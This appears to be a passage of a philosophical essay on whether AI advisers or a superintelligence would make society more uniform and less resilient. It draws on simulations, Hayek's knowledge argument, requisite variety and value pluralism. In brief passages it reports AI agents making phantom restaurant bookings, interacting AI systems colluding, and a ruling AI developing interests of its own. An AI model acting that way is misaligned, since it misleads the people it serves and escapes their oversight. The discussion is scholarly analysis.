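Society can get this benefit without keeping everyone apart. Hedden and Raghavan cite work showing that a small share of people who like taking risks, or who don't strictly follow recommendations, can try enough options for everyone else. This supports critics of premise 4, whose argument needs only a few people to keep experimenting. Scarcity also helps, since firms that agree on a ranking still can't all hire the same person. In a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, firms with separate information still did better than firms with ordinary shared information. But when the shared system started with all the separate firms' information, it hired better people than they did and was about as good at finding out who was best.

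### Searching a rugged landscape

The back-pain patients choose between two options, but most real problems involve many choices that affect each other. Researchers often represent such a problem as a landscape, where each point is a combination of choices and its height is how well that combination works. A smooth landscape has one hill, so anyone who keeps walking uphill reaches the top. A rugged landscape has many peaks of different heights.

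Suppose a baker can use wet or dry dough and a hot or cool oven. Dry dough makes bread that scores 6 in a cool oven and 4 in a hot one. Wet dough makes bread that scores 3 in a cool oven and 10 in a hot one. If the baker starts with dry dough and a cool oven and changes one thing at a time, either change makes the bread worse. She will stay at 6 unless she meets someone who started with a different combination.

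The NK model extends this to N yes-or-no choices, each of which affects the result in a way that depends on K others. The quality of a combination d is:

f(d) = (1/N) × [φ₁(d) + φ₂(d) + … + φ_N(d)]

Each φ is the contribution of one choice, given the K choices it depends on. If K is 0, people can settle each choice separately. A higher K makes the landscape more rugged.

*Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) used this model to simulate communities of 100 researchers, with N at 20 and K at 5. The researchers could copy a successful colleague, change one choice at random, or ask an AI about 4 of the 20 choices. A uniform AI passed on what one of the best researchers was doing. A personalised AI tried every combination of the four choices and recommended the one that worked best with the researcher's other sixteen.

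In the runs where the AI replaced some of the copying, communities with the uniform AI did well at first but settled on worse solutions. The personalised AI gave the best results when researchers consulted it on a quarter of the possible occasions. When they consulted it on three quarters, the community with the personalised AI also settled too soon, and a community where only half the researchers had the AI did best. In the runs where the AI replaced researchers' own experiments, the community with the uniform AI always did worst.

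Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, tested more kinds of AI and more kinds of problem. They again simulated 100 researchers making 20 choices, but the AI could advise on half of the choices, and in the main results K was 9. In each round, a researcher acts as follows:

1. With a probability of 10 per cent, the researcher looks at colleagues' work and copies the most successful one if that is an improvement.
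2. Otherwise, the researcher either asks the AI or changes one choice within their own expertise.
3. The researcher keeps the change only if it improves the result.

Fazelpour and colleagues varied how cleanly the problem splits into the half that the AI can advise on and the half that it can't. For each half, they measured the share of links between choices that stay inside it, counting each choice as linked to itself. The share is 1 if the halves are completely separate and 0.5 if choices depend equally on both. They ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the results with those of a community that had no AI.

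The uniform AI copied the best researcher's choices in its half of the problem. It reduced diversity by 25 per cent on average, measured by how many choices two researchers differed on and how long those differences lasted. But the community still ended up with better solutions if the share of internal links was at least 0.8 and people used the AI in moderation. When the share was 0.7 or lower, the AI helped little or not at all, and heavy use did harm. Advice copied from one researcher often didn't fit another's remaining choices, and checking it took time away from experiments.

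The benefits also depended on how capable people were without the AI. Researchers who could experiment with only 5 of the 20 choices kept small gains to the end, whereas those who could experiment with 15 gained at first but often finished worse off than they would have without the AI. This makes deskilling hard to notice, because if relying on AI made people worse at searching on their own, the AI would look more useful by comparison.

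Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first had the AI copy a random member of the top tenth of researchers instead of the very best one, which improved the community's results on problems that split cleanly into parts but not on closely connected ones. The second had the AI recommend the single change that would help each researcher most. This improved results on every kind of problem, and at low rates of use the community was as diverse as one without AI, or slightly more so. Researchers gained more from this personalised AI if they concentrated their own experiments on the half of the problem it couldn't advise on.

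These results support the personalisation objection, but the personalised AI had unrealistic advantages. It had perfect information about each researcher's situation and the effect of every change. The researchers could also tell immediately whether advice was good, whereas real scientists can follow a bad method for years.

The simulations also show that sameness isn't harmful in itself. By the end of nearly every run, with or without AI, all 100 researchers were doing the same thing. They did worse when they became alike before finding a good solution. The landscape in this model never changes, so there is nothing left to discover once the researchers find the best solution.

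### Whether a superintelligence could explore for everyone

The uniform AI in these simulations can only pass on what people have already found, but a superintelligence could search for itself. Twenty yes-or-no choices allow 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, so even an ordinary computer could check them all if it could calculate how well each one works. It could then recommend the best combination to everyone, and nobody would be worse off for becoming alike.

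But some things can't be calculated from what is already known. A superintelligence might not be able to predict how a new kind of school would affect its pupils thirty years later until some children had attended it. To find out, it would have to send children to a school that currently looks second best.

Computer scientists have methods for this. The Upper Confidence Bound algorithm, which Hedden and Raghavan describe, gives extra credit to options that few people have tried. In a common version, the score is:

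score = average result so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of tries and n is the number of tries of that option. Suppose one treatment has averaged 0.6 over 100 patients and another has averaged 0.5 over 4 patients. The first scores about 0.90 and the second about 2.02, so the algorithm recommends the second treatment until its record is long enough to judge.

The fifth patient might object, and a farmer might refuse to risk a harvest on a trial that mostly helps the neighbours. But Hedden and Raghavan note that Google and Netflix already show people less promising results to learn from them, and customers don't seem to leave. A superintelligence could also pay volunteers or ask people who enjoy being first. So a society that shares one adviser can keep exploring if somebody builds exploration into the adviser's objective.

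### Enough responses for whatever happens

A society's circumstances change as new diseases spread, rivers dry up and rivals invent things, so it may later need responses that have no use today. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby expressed this as the law of requisite variety: a regulator, meaning anything that acts to keep a system in an acceptable state, needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces.

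Suppose a town faces twelve kinds of emergency and has four possible responses. Suppose also that each response leads to a different outcome in each kind of emergency, and that only one outcome is acceptable. Each response then works for at most one kind, so the town can handle at most four. However clever its officials are, the town needs twelve responses to handle them all.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, apply the principle to humanity as a whole. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they treat requisite variety as one of its requirements. They think civilisation has been resilient because it has many peoples, institutions and ways of doing things, which fail for unrelated reasons. They fear that AI is reducing this variety. They cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88 per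 cent of the market in which businesses pay for direct access to language models. If those models learn from overlapping data and have similar designs, many people could start making the same few mistakes instead of different ones.

Much of this argument is about correlated error, which is a different problem from having too few ways to respond. The town might fail because all its advisers misread a flood warning, or because it owns no boats. More independent advisers would help with the first problem but not the second.

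Chin and colleagues' example of the payments company Klarna fits Ashby's principle better. Klarna reported that an AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents and settled routine queries in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 for people. But the service got much worse in unusual cases, and the company went back to hiring people.

A superintelligence would presumably handle unusual cases better than Klarna's assistant. It might know more responses to a drought than all the farmers and engineers in a country, so a society that used it could have far more requisite variety, even if its people were very alike. Ashby's principle doesn't require the responses to belong to different people. If any member of a fire crew might arrive first, a crew whose ten members all know the same ten techniques is better prepared than one whose members each know a different one.

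Not every kind of variety helps a society. Differences in how people dress, for example, don't make a town better prepared for a flood. Premise 4 holds only if people lose differences that would have been useful, such as knowledge of different crops or different ways of settling disputes.

Requisite variety matters most when the AI fails. If a solar storm cut off the data centres, people would have only the responses they had kept. A country where some people still farmed, navigated and kept accounts without AI would have more responses available. But a country could also preserve those responses through backup systems and regular practice, while leaving ordinary life as uniform as people liked.

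Chin and colleagues suggest that AI regulation borrow from bank regulation. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have sorted the most important banks into five groups by importance and required larger safety buffers from banks in the higher groups. They keep the top group empty as a warning to banks that might grow into it. Similar rules could place heavier duties on an AI company as more of society came to depend on it. Chin and colleagues also favour helping new competitors, although new companies add little variety if their models give the same answers.

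### Needing one another less

AI could also weaken a society without making people more alike. In *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that the greatest effects of advanced AI will come from "superintelligent tools that serve human interests too well", which will erode people's dependence on one another. He offers this as a speculative story for a general audience and warns readers not to expect much rigour.

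An argument of this kind seems to need four steps:

1. People keep up many of their ties partly because they need things from each other, such as income, childcare, advice and company.
2. AI provides more and more of these things, and does so better, more cheaply and without wanting anything in return.
3. People therefore ask less of each other, meet less often and get less practice at compromise.
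4. The ties weaken, along with the clubs, firms and neighbourhoods that depended on them.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) supports the middle steps. It describes AI companions that share a person's interests and sense of humour, leave them alone when they want to be, and never start a fight or ask for a compromise. It says many people feel that something important would be lost if we stopped learning to understand one another. It also notes that AI could enfeeble people while doing only what they tell it to.

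Personalisation makes this problem worse. An AI with detailed information about a person can suggest a life that suits him and nobody else. This protects the differences between people, but it also gives him less reason to put up with friends who know him less well. So even if the main objection to premise 2 succeeds completely, social complexity could still fall, because it includes the density of the ties between people.

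Suppose a village has 100 people and each relies on 20 others, who rely on them in return. That makes 1,000 ties out of 4,950 possible pairs, or about 20 per cent. If AI takes over most of what the villagers did for each other, and each relies on only 5 people, the number of ties falls to 250, or about 5 per cent. The villagers could still all have different habits, beliefs and possessions.

A network can lose many ties before it breaks up. In a very large population where ties form at random, an average of five ties per person connects about 99 per cent of people to one another, directly or through others. An average of two still connects about 80 per cent. If the average falls below one, the network breaks into small groups. Real ties cluster within families and towns, so a real society would probably break up sooner. This suggests that people might notice little change for a long time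 and then lose contact with much of society fairly quickly.

Step 1 is open to doubt because people also spend time together for pleasure. Retired people with good pensions still join choirs, and if AI did the shopping and the tax returns, people might have more time for their friends. However, the ties most at risk seem to be those formed through need, which bring people into contact with others they would never have chosen as friends, such as a plumber who votes for the other party.

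History also gives some reason to doubt step 4. Insurance, supermarkets and care homes made people less dependent on relatives and neighbours, but societies became more complex because people came to depend on more strangers instead. AI would break this pattern only if it replaced the strangers too. If thousands of people still mined metals, built data centres and settled legal disputes, someone who talked only to their AI would depend on them as much as anyone does today.

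Sameness can add to the loss of ties when people become alike in their abilities, even if their tastes still differ. A baker and a carpenter who live next door to each other have good reason to trade. If AI and household robots let each of them make any bread or furniture they like, they no longer have that reason.

### Sameness that supports complexity

Some kinds of sameness make a society more complex. In a market with 1,000 goods and no money, traders would need 499,500 exchange rates, one for every pair of goods. With a single currency, they need only 1,000 prices. This lets strangers trade easily, which makes it practical to earn a living from specialized work such as repairing violins. A common language has a similar effect because it lets any of its speakers work together.

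A superintelligence that got everyone to use the same plugs, contracts and units of measurement might therefore create more new occupations than it destroyed.

A defender of premise 4 can reply that shared standards such as money and language help people with different plans deal with each other without determining what they buy or say, whereas an adviser influences the plans themselves. This is a good reply, but it covers only part of what people would ask an AI. It applies to advice about which career to choose, but less to help with wording a contract, which is close to providing a standard. The danger to complexity comes mainly from sameness in careers, skills and ventures.

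Complexity also uses up resources. If Tainter is right that extra specialists and offices bring diminishing returns, a society that can manage with fewer of them isn't necessarily weaker. It may have more food, money and labour to spare in an emergency. Suppose an AI takes over a town's water supply and the engineers lose their jobs. If they find other work that people want, the town has as many roles as before and better water. If there is no other work for them, the town is richer but simpler, and in ten years it may have nobody who can run the pumps without the AI.

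## Whether a superintelligence could do the work of many separate decisions

Someone who favors handing decisions to AI can accept that people would become more alike and still deny that society would be worse off. They can argue that variety was useful because no single adviser knew enough to decide well for everybody, and that a superintelligence would know enough. Economists spent much of the twentieth century debating whether a central planner could replace a market, which is a similar question.

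### Hayek's knowledge argument

Hayek wrote in 1945 that the data for running an economy "are never for the whole society given to a single mind", a line that Atreides (2023) quotes in *The Human Governance Problem*. Masala (2024), in *Algorithms and the Abuse of Reason*, traces the argument through Hayek's other essays. It has roughly five steps:

1. Useful facts are scattered among millions of people. A baker knows that her oven is about to fail, and a driver knows which bridge floods in spring.
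2. What people know and expect changes whenever they deal with one another, so a central record soon goes out of date.
3. A planner therefore can't have all the relevant facts in time to decide well for everyone.
4. Prices summarise those facts. If frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price goes up, and people on other continents drink less coffee without ever hearing about the frost.
5. People who decide separately, guided by prices, therefore use more knowledge than any planner could.

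Step 3 could mean that the facts exist but are too scattered to collect, or that they do not exist until people choose and trade. Masala finds both readings in Hayek, who treated prices as a way to pass on what people know and competition as a way to discover what does not yet exist.

### Collecting scattered facts

If the facts exist and are merely scattered, more computing power should help. In the 1930s, as Masala recounts, the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that a socialist state could set prices by trial and error. Suppose that at a price of £p a sack, bakers want 100 − 2p sacks of flour and millers offer 3p. The planner knows neither formula. It starts at £12 and raises the price by £1 for every ten sacks of shortage:

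| Price | Sacks wanted | Sacks offered | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| £12 | 76 | 36 | 40 |
| £16 | 68 | 48 | 20 |
| £18 | 64 | 54 | 10 |
| £19 | 62 | 57 | 5 |

The price approaches £20, at which bakers want 60 sacks and millers offer 60. The planner never has to find out why anybody wants flour. By the 1960s Lange thought that computers could skip the trial and error by solving all the equations in less than a second, and he described the market as "a computing device of the preelectronic age". Cockshott and Cottrell updated his reply in 1993, arguing that computers and telecommunications could match supply to demand as conditions changed. In 2016 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, compared data to an X-ray machine for the economy.

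Planners also need people to report honestly. *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance* (Hughes, 2018) notes that the Soviet Union took years to gather the information for a single plan, and that the figures from its enterprises were widely known to be useless. Suppose two bakers each need 60 sacks, and a planner divides 100 sacks in proportion to what they request. If one asks for 60 and the other asks for 90, the honest baker gets 40 and the other gets the full 60. Charging for each sack would discourage exaggeration, but it would bring back prices. A superintelligence that could see each bakery's sales would be harder to fool.

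Delegation creates a different problem. Lange's planner learns from the shortages that arise when bakers and millers decide for themselves what to buy and sell. If they all follow an AI's advice, the shortages mostly reflect that advice. The AI could still ask people whether they were happy with the result, but it would lose an easy way of catching its own mistakes.

### Facts that don't exist yet

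Suppose someone wants to open a café where customers can mend their bicycles. Nobody knows how many people would come, because even the future regulars have never thought about it. A faster computer can't collect this information because it doesn't exist yet. Masala concludes that algorithms can't replace prices and competition.

This doesn't put a superintelligence at a disadvantage to the café's owner, who doesn't know the answer either. The superintelligence might guess better than she could, and it could arrange a trial where guessing failed. So Hayek's point about discovery shows that somebody has to try new things, but it doesn't show that the decisions about what to try have to be divided among many people.

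Separate deciders give an unusual idea more chances of being approved. Suppose twenty lenders judge independently, and each approves 10 per cent of good but unusual ideas. The chance that at least one lender approves such an idea is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. An AI that approved 60 per cent of these ideas would be a far better judge than any of the lenders, but if everyone followed its verdict, more good ideas would go untried.

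The lenders also waste more money. If each approves 5 per cent of bad ideas, about 64 per cent of bad ideas find a backer, while a careful AI might back only 10 per cent. The extra discoveries are worth the waste only if an occasional great idea does enough good. An AI built to explore could copy the lenders by backing some ideas it expects to fail.

### Steering a whole society

To do everything that separate decisions do, a superintelligence would have to manage how those decisions affect each other. Gaus argues that nobody can do this for a complex society. He distinguishes changing a society's rules, which a parliament can do reliably, from guiding the society towards a chosen result. Guiding it requires knowing its current state, which state would be better, and which action would lead to that better state.

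One obstacle is that rules interact. A ban on squatting has different effects depending on zoning, care for the homeless, mental health services and the local housing market. Two nearly identical sets of rules can therefore have very different results, and in the extreme case a small reform is no better than a random change. Governments also usually care about several things. Gaus accepts that a government interested only in how the minimum wage affects employment might have some control, though even that effect is surprisingly uncertain. If the government also cares about rents, crime and family life, each correction will disturb something else.

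Gaus considers two ways around this problem. The first is to reform one part of society at a time, as Simon's idea of partly independent parts would suggest. But each part may itself be complex, and the things people build tend to become more entangled as they develop. The first jet engine had one moving part, while current ones have more than 22,000 and depend on the makers of alloys and computers. The second is to run experiments. Evolution can test huge numbers of variants and discard most of them, but a country can try only a few kinds of pension system, and shouldn't assign people to them at random to see which ones fail. Even a good trial shows only that a policy worked in one place at one time.

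Gaus had voters and human experts in mind, so some of his points apply less to a superintelligence. For example, he imagines people complaining that their shoes pinch. The pinching comes from an arch support that also protects them from crippling backache, so a governor who acted on the complaints would leave them worse off. But an AI that understood feet and backs much better than people do might see that the support was preventing backache.

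Sensitivity to small differences is harder to overcome. If the error in a social forecast doubles every month, measuring everything a thousand times more accurately lets a planner forecast only about ten months further ahead, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Measuring a million times more accurately adds about twenty months.

A planner that can correct its course every day may not need to predict far ahead. People keep a room warm without forecasting next month's weather, because they know which way to turn the dial. Gaus replies that in a highly complex society, the governor may not know which change would help. He is probably right about some questions and wrong about others. He also says that people's habit of copying one another helps keep real societies out of chaos, which suggests that similar policies often do have similar results.

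### Whether a computer could keep up

The economist Devereaux (2019), in *Approaching the Singularity Behind the Veil of Incomputability*, uses the theory of computation to argue for a limit on what a superintelligence could do. Her definition of computability is demanding, since it requires that a computer be able to simulate a process faster than the process unfolds. A simulation that finishes after the events it simulates can't help anyone plan for them.

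She thinks societies fail this test. Economic models often go straight from typical individuals to national totals, but most of what matters happens in between, where people form firms, movements and norms. A planner generally can't replace all that interaction with a simple formula.

The range of possibilities also keeps growing. If people can combine any of n products into something new, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, so every new product doubles the number. To check them all, a planner would have to double its computing power with each new product.

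Devereaux adds that a planner may be unable to decide whether one state of society is better than another, particularly where events go in cycles. Voting is a simple example of how such a comparison can fail. If one person ranks three plans A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No plan is best by majority vote, however much computing power is available.

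These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could plan a society perfectly, but markets don't meet that standard either, since no entrepreneur checks 2ⁿ combinations. Approximate forecasts can also be useful. Devereaux herself says that models that took account of complexity did better than conventional ones on, for example, the 2008 financial crisis and the Arab Spring uprisings. A superintelligence might greatly extend that advantage without simulating a whole society.

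She favours using many algorithms in government, from public and private sources, with regular tests of their results and a way to change the ones that go wrong. This would preserve separate decisions, but competing programs, rather than people, would make some of them.

### People who adapt to the optimiser

A planner's forecasts can also fail because people respond to the planner. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi and colleagues argue that a lone optimiser therefore undermines itself. They call an AI solipsistic if its developers treat the world as a source of data that doesn't react to what the AI does.

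Hiring is one example (the numbers here are invented). An employer's program analyses past applications, 30 per cent of which mentioned volunteering. Of the applicants who mentioned it, 80 per cent did well in the job, compared with 50 per cent of the rest. The program therefore hires only people who mention volunteering. Applicants work this out and all start to mention it, so it no longer helps predict who will do well. Now only 59 per cent of the people hired do well, the average for all applicants.

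Trivedi and colleagues use the term endogenous non-stationarity for a change of this kind, in which putting an AI to use alters how the world behaves because others adapt to it. (If a recession had changed who applied, the change would be exogenous, since the program didn't cause it.) They call the resulting loss of performance the train-test-deploy gap:

gap = performance on past data − performance once in use

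In the example, the gap is 80 − 59, or 21 percentage points.

They call an optimiser self-undermining when changes that improve its results on past data worsen its results in use. Suppose the employer's program picks some hires from people who mention volunteering and the rest at random from all applicants. Suppose also that people falsely add the CV line in proportion to how much the program relies on it. If the program picks half its hires from people who mention volunteering, half of those who wouldn't otherwise have mentioned it now claim to have done it.

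| Share of hires picked by the CV line | Do well, according to past data | Do well in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59% | 59% |
| 35% | 66% | 62% |
| 70% | 74% | 61% |
| 100% | 80% | 59% |

A little reliance on the line helps. When reliance exceeds about 35 per cent, the program's results on past data keep improving, but it makes worse hires.

The hiring example shows that an optimiser can foresee simple kinds of adaptation and stop at 35 per cent. Trivedi and colleagues give three plausible reasons why prediction may still not be enough. First, a powerful new AI creates situations that have no precedent in its data. Second, people may change their behaviour again once they know that the AI is predicting it. Third, there are too many people, institutions and programs to model together, so developers tend to treat most of them as fixed, which repeats the original mistake.

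Their formal result also depends on the assumption that other people's adaptations harm the optimiser's results. This fits an employer whose applicants want to look better than they are, but it fits less well when the AI works for the people who adapt. For example, if someone learns to cook because an AI keeps suggesting recipes, the next recipes will probably turn out better.

One of the paper's own examples suggests that a single adviser might sometimes do better than several. In it, three competing AI systems book restaurant tables for their users and make phantom bookings to secure more seats. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and tables stay empty in restaurants that are officially full. A superintelligence that served all the diners and restaurants would have no reason to make phantom bookings.

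The paper's radiology example is more troubling for defenders of delegation, because nobody in it is trying to outwit anyone. Junior doctors learn to read scans with an AI's annotations, and senior doctors lose some of their skill through disuse, so both catch fewer of the AI's errors. The doctors confirm the AI's suggestions and the AI learns from their confirmations, much as in the loop that Qiu and colleagues modelled.

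Trivedi and colleagues consider the objection that one well-designed system is safer and easier to oversee than many interacting ones, which can collude or fall into races. They agree that interacting systems fail in these ways, but point out that a single system also has to operate among people and institutions that respond to it, and that if it is subtly wrong, there is no rival system to expose the fault.

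### The case for planning with AI

The strongest case for planning compares AI with how people run things now. Atreides argues that people have already built systems too complex for them to understand. The US tariff schedule ran to 4,334 pages in 2022, and single bills in Congress often approach or exceed 1,000 pages. Nobody keeps all of this in mind, so officials simplify, rely on instinct or hire consultants with the same limits. In 1922, for example, American states began dividing up 15 million acre-feet of water a year from the Colorado River, significantly more than its average flow.

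Atreides blames this for more than twenty years of drought. That overstates the effect, because a bad allocation can drain reservoirs but doesn't reduce rainfall. Still, an AI that only added up the water correctly would have helped. The example also weakens any argument that relies on the wisdom of separate decisions, because people made many separate decisions about using that river without correcting the original error.

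Atreides works at a laboratory developing AI systems of the kind he recommends, so he has an interest in the conclusion. He wants many AIs, each with its own perspective and a fondness for the culture it serves, rather than a single planner. They would advise governments without deciding for them. He thinks groups reason better when their members see things differently, and that even the most intelligent AI would benefit from human perspectives. He also hopes the AIs could share everything they know with each other, which might make them more alike over time.

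Hughes goes further and thinks democratic planning could eventually replace markets. He points to the planning large companies already do. When he wrote, Walmart ran more than 11,000 stores in 27 countries and held an average of $32 billion in inventory. Its software forecast demand from live sales, reordered goods and routed lorries. By his account, this system was bigger than the economies of 157 countries.

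Walmart shows that a planner can handle a large amount of information, but it plans inside a market. It can compare suppliers' prices, its customers can shop elsewhere, and a rival can stock whatever it has overlooked. None of this would be true if Walmart planned the whole economy. Hughes treats the objection from Hayek's tradition as mainly about computing, so his answer deals better with facts scattered among many people than with facts nobody has discovered yet.

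Hughes does not want an AI ruler either. He says decisions about public resources are political and require debate, and a ruling AI would probably develop interests of its own. He wants software that helps citizens watch governments and companies, argue with each other and vote. His planners would therefore depend on people who notice different problems and disagree about them. If everyone consulted the same AI about what to notice and how to vote, this oversight would be much weaker.

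### Uniform people are easier to plan for

Critics of delegation often fear that AI will make people alike, and also doubt that anyone could plan for a society as varied as ours. These two worries are in tension, because planning would be easier if people did become alike.

Suppose a planner has to understand how each kind of person deals with every kind, including their own. With k kinds of people, there are k(k + 1)/2 combinations, so a thousand kinds make 500,500, ten make 55, and one makes 1. When there are fewer kinds of people, the planner also needs less information about tastes, fewer kinds of product and fewer exceptions to its rules.

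Gaus traces much of a society's unpredictability to the differences between people, and says that imitation reduces that unpredictability. He also says that centralised democratic steering can work only if diversity falls, as it does for a while in a neighbourhood where crime is rising. People there who disagree about most things share a goal and care less about side effects. Gaus therefore prefers groups that form around particular problems and stay just large enough to include those affected. A society of very similar people would resemble that neighbourhood permanently, so it would meet his condition for centralised steering.

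The argument that nobody can plan a society is therefore weakest if people become alike. Anyone who argues both that AI cannot plan a society and that it makes people alike has to say when each complaint applies. While people still differ a great deal, an AI that tried to coordinate everyone would face all the difficulties that Hayek and Gaus describe. Decades later, if people had become alike, it might face few of them. Its plans would improve even if it had learned nothing and had no incentive to simplify the people it served.

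This makes a planner's success hard to interpret. If 95 per cent of people are happy with the meals an AI plans for them, the AI may have learned to satisfy a wide range of tastes, or people's tastes may have become more alike. Anyone who cites the result as proof that the AI now does what variety used to do would need to rule out the second explanation, for example by checking how well the AI serves people who grew up without it.

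Uniformity doesn't make everything predictable, though. The fifty AI commuters kept crowding onto one road because they were copies of the same model. Uniform tastes would help a planner predict what people wanted for dinner, but not what a new virus would do.

A planner that had adjusted to uniform people might cope badly if they began to differ again. For example, a religious revival or a new art movement might lead a tenth of the population to live in ways nobody had tried for fifty years. The AI would have little recent data about them, and the shops, lenders and officials who once dealt with unusual people might be gone.

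## Whether becoming alike is a loss

A planner could serve uniform people very well and still leave them with worse lives than they would have had in a more varied society. Premise 5 is that a society weakened by sameness has lost something, and that the gains from better decisions do not outweigh the loss. Variety can protect a society against failure, but if that were its only value, good backup systems could replace much of it. People might also value variety because it helps them learn how to live, reflects goods that nobody can rank on one scale, or is good in itself.

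These reasons have different implications for someone choosing a career. Suppose Ruth is 20 and would make a good midwife or a good composer, so she asks a superintelligence which to choose. It tells her to become a midwife, and it gives the same advice to everyone with similar gifts.

### Learning how to live

Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a society needs "experiments of living" for much the same reason it needs free debate. People make mistakes, and most of their truths are only half true, so somebody has to try different ways of life to show what each is worth. He thought only a few people's experiments would improve on established practice, but that human life would stagnate without them.

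He also limited this argument, saying that different opinions and ways of life are useful "while mankind are imperfect", until people become much better at seeing all sides of the truth. A superintelligence might see them that well. If it could reliably tell Ruth how a composer's life would go for her, nobody would have to live that life to find out. This reason for variety therefore gets weaker as AI improves.

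Mill thought it absurd to live as if experience had taught people nothing about which ways of life are better. But he had three objections to letting other people's customs decide:

1. Their experience may be too narrow, or they may have misinterpreted it.
2. They may have interpreted it correctly, but their conclusion may not suit this person.
3. Even if the custom is good and suits the person, following it merely because it is the custom doesn't exercise their judgement, which improves only with use.

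The first two objections wouldn't apply to a superintelligence that knew Ruth well, but the third applies even to perfect advice. Mill accepts that someone could be guided onto a good path without using their own judgement, but he doubts their worth as a human being. He imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles, try legal cases and even say prayers. He thinks replacing real people with these machines would be a considerable loss, even though most people fall far short of what they could become.

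However, this defence of choosing gives little reason to value variety. If a thousand people think hard and all decide to become midwives, they have used their judgement as fully as a thousand people who decide on different careers. Mill compared human nature to a tree that grows according to its own inward forces, so he would have expected people who choose for themselves to turn out different. If he was right, widespread sameness would be a sign that people had stopped choosing, but the harm would come from not choosing rather than from the sameness. An adviser could avoid that harm by describing both careers and leaving the decision to Ruth.

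### Goods that no single scale can rank

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, the best-known value pluralist, held that basic goods such as liberty and equality can conflict, and that people who choose between them give up something valuable even when they choose well. Ruth faces a small conflict of this kind between midwifery, which offers more opportunity to care for others, and composing, which offers more creative achievement.

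Another philosopher, Joseph Raz, called two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. He suggested a way to recognise such cases, which works like this for Ruth:

1. She thinks carefully and concludes that neither career is better than the other.
2. If the two were exactly equal, any small improvement to one of them would make it the better choice.
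3. The hospital offers midwives another £500 a year. That makes midwifery slightly better than it was, but it still isn't better than composing.
4. The two careers were therefore not equal in the first place.

No numerical score can reproduce these judgements. If neither original career is better, composing and midwifery must have the same score. If neither is better after midwifery pays £500 more, composing must also have the same score as midwifery with the extra money. Midwifery would then score the same with and without the £500, but it must score higher with the money because the money is an improvement.

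An optimiser picks whatever scores highest, so it has to drop one of Ruth's judgements. In practice it would probably score each career on several criteria and weight them. Suppose midwifery gets 9 for care and 4 for creativity, while composing gets 3 and 8. If care has a weight of w and creativity 1 − w, midwifery scores 4 + 5w and composing scores 8 − 5w.

| Weight on care | Midwifery | Composing |
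|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

Midwifery scores higher whenever w is above 0.4. If care and creativity are incommensurable, nothing about them makes 0.5 correct and 0.3 a mistake, so whoever sets the weight adds a ranking that is not in the values themselves. If the optimiser uses 0.5 for everyone, a thousand people in Ruth's position will all become midwives. If they had chosen for themselves, they might have split between the two careers without any of them choosing badly.

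The problem grows with the number of criteria. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) imagines someone comparing products on 24 criteria, such as safety, elegance and sustainability. Elegance can't be measured precisely, and no one can establish whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or one and a half times. Adding up the scores may not work either, since one criterion may matter more when another is low.

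Learning the weights from people's behaviour is difficult too. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) questions the assumption that an AI can infer values from what people do. It uses the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's study of cockfights in Bali, where a man might stake a large part of a year's income at even odds on a bird that was clearly outmatched. He did this to show loyalty to his allies and save face, but an observer who saw only the bets would think him irrational or very bad at judging birds. Similarly, Ruth may practise the piano for four hours a day because she loves music or because she is afraid of disappointing her father. A superintelligence would be better at telling these motives apart, but it still couldn't find the correct weight if there isn't one.

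Even if Ruth's eventual choice of career shows which one she values more, and so implies a score, a score that depends on her choice can't help her make it. Kloumann and Tygert (2020) point out in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* that one can always invent such a function afterwards, by giving 1 to whatever happened and 0 to everything else.

Incommensurability has critics. Perhaps one career is better for Ruth and she just doesn't know which. A superintelligence could then tell her. The philosopher John Broome thinks many such cases are vague, much as it can be vague whether a man is bald. On either view, the extra £500 doesn't settle Ruth's choice, so Raz's test can't rule them out. The possibility that Ruth is merely ignorant threatens pluralism more here than in ordinary life, because a superintelligence would know much more about how each career would turn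 out. But even if it knew every consequence of both careers, it might not know how much creative achievement is worth compared with care.

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that options like these can be compared. An excellent midwife clearly has a better career than a terrible composer, even though the two careers serve different goals. When two options are about as good as each other but not exactly equal, Chang calls them "on a par". She argues that people can then commit to one option, and that doing so gives them a new reason to prefer it. If she is right, an AI can't find the right option in advance, because the person's decision helps make it right.

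A pluralist AI could still give useful advice. Suppose a third career scores 2 for care and 3 for creativity. It is worse than composing on both, so the AI can rule it out without weights. Economists use a similar idea: an arrangement is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Kloumann and Tygert note that there are usually many such arrangements and that efficiency alone is not enough to choose between them. The AI could therefore give Ruth a short list of good careers and let her pick.

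### Whether some ways of living are better

A value monist thinks there is one basic good, such as happiness, so care should be weighted by how much happiness it brings. On this view, values seem incommensurable only because we haven't measured them carefully enough. A monist would count it as progress if people became alike because they were all moving towards happier lives.

This reply is strong, and much of it holds even if monism is false. Vaccination made people more alike, because everyone is now free of smallpox, and nobody regrets that. The abolition of slavery removed two social roles, the slave and the slave owner. Both changes would lower a count of roles or ways of life.

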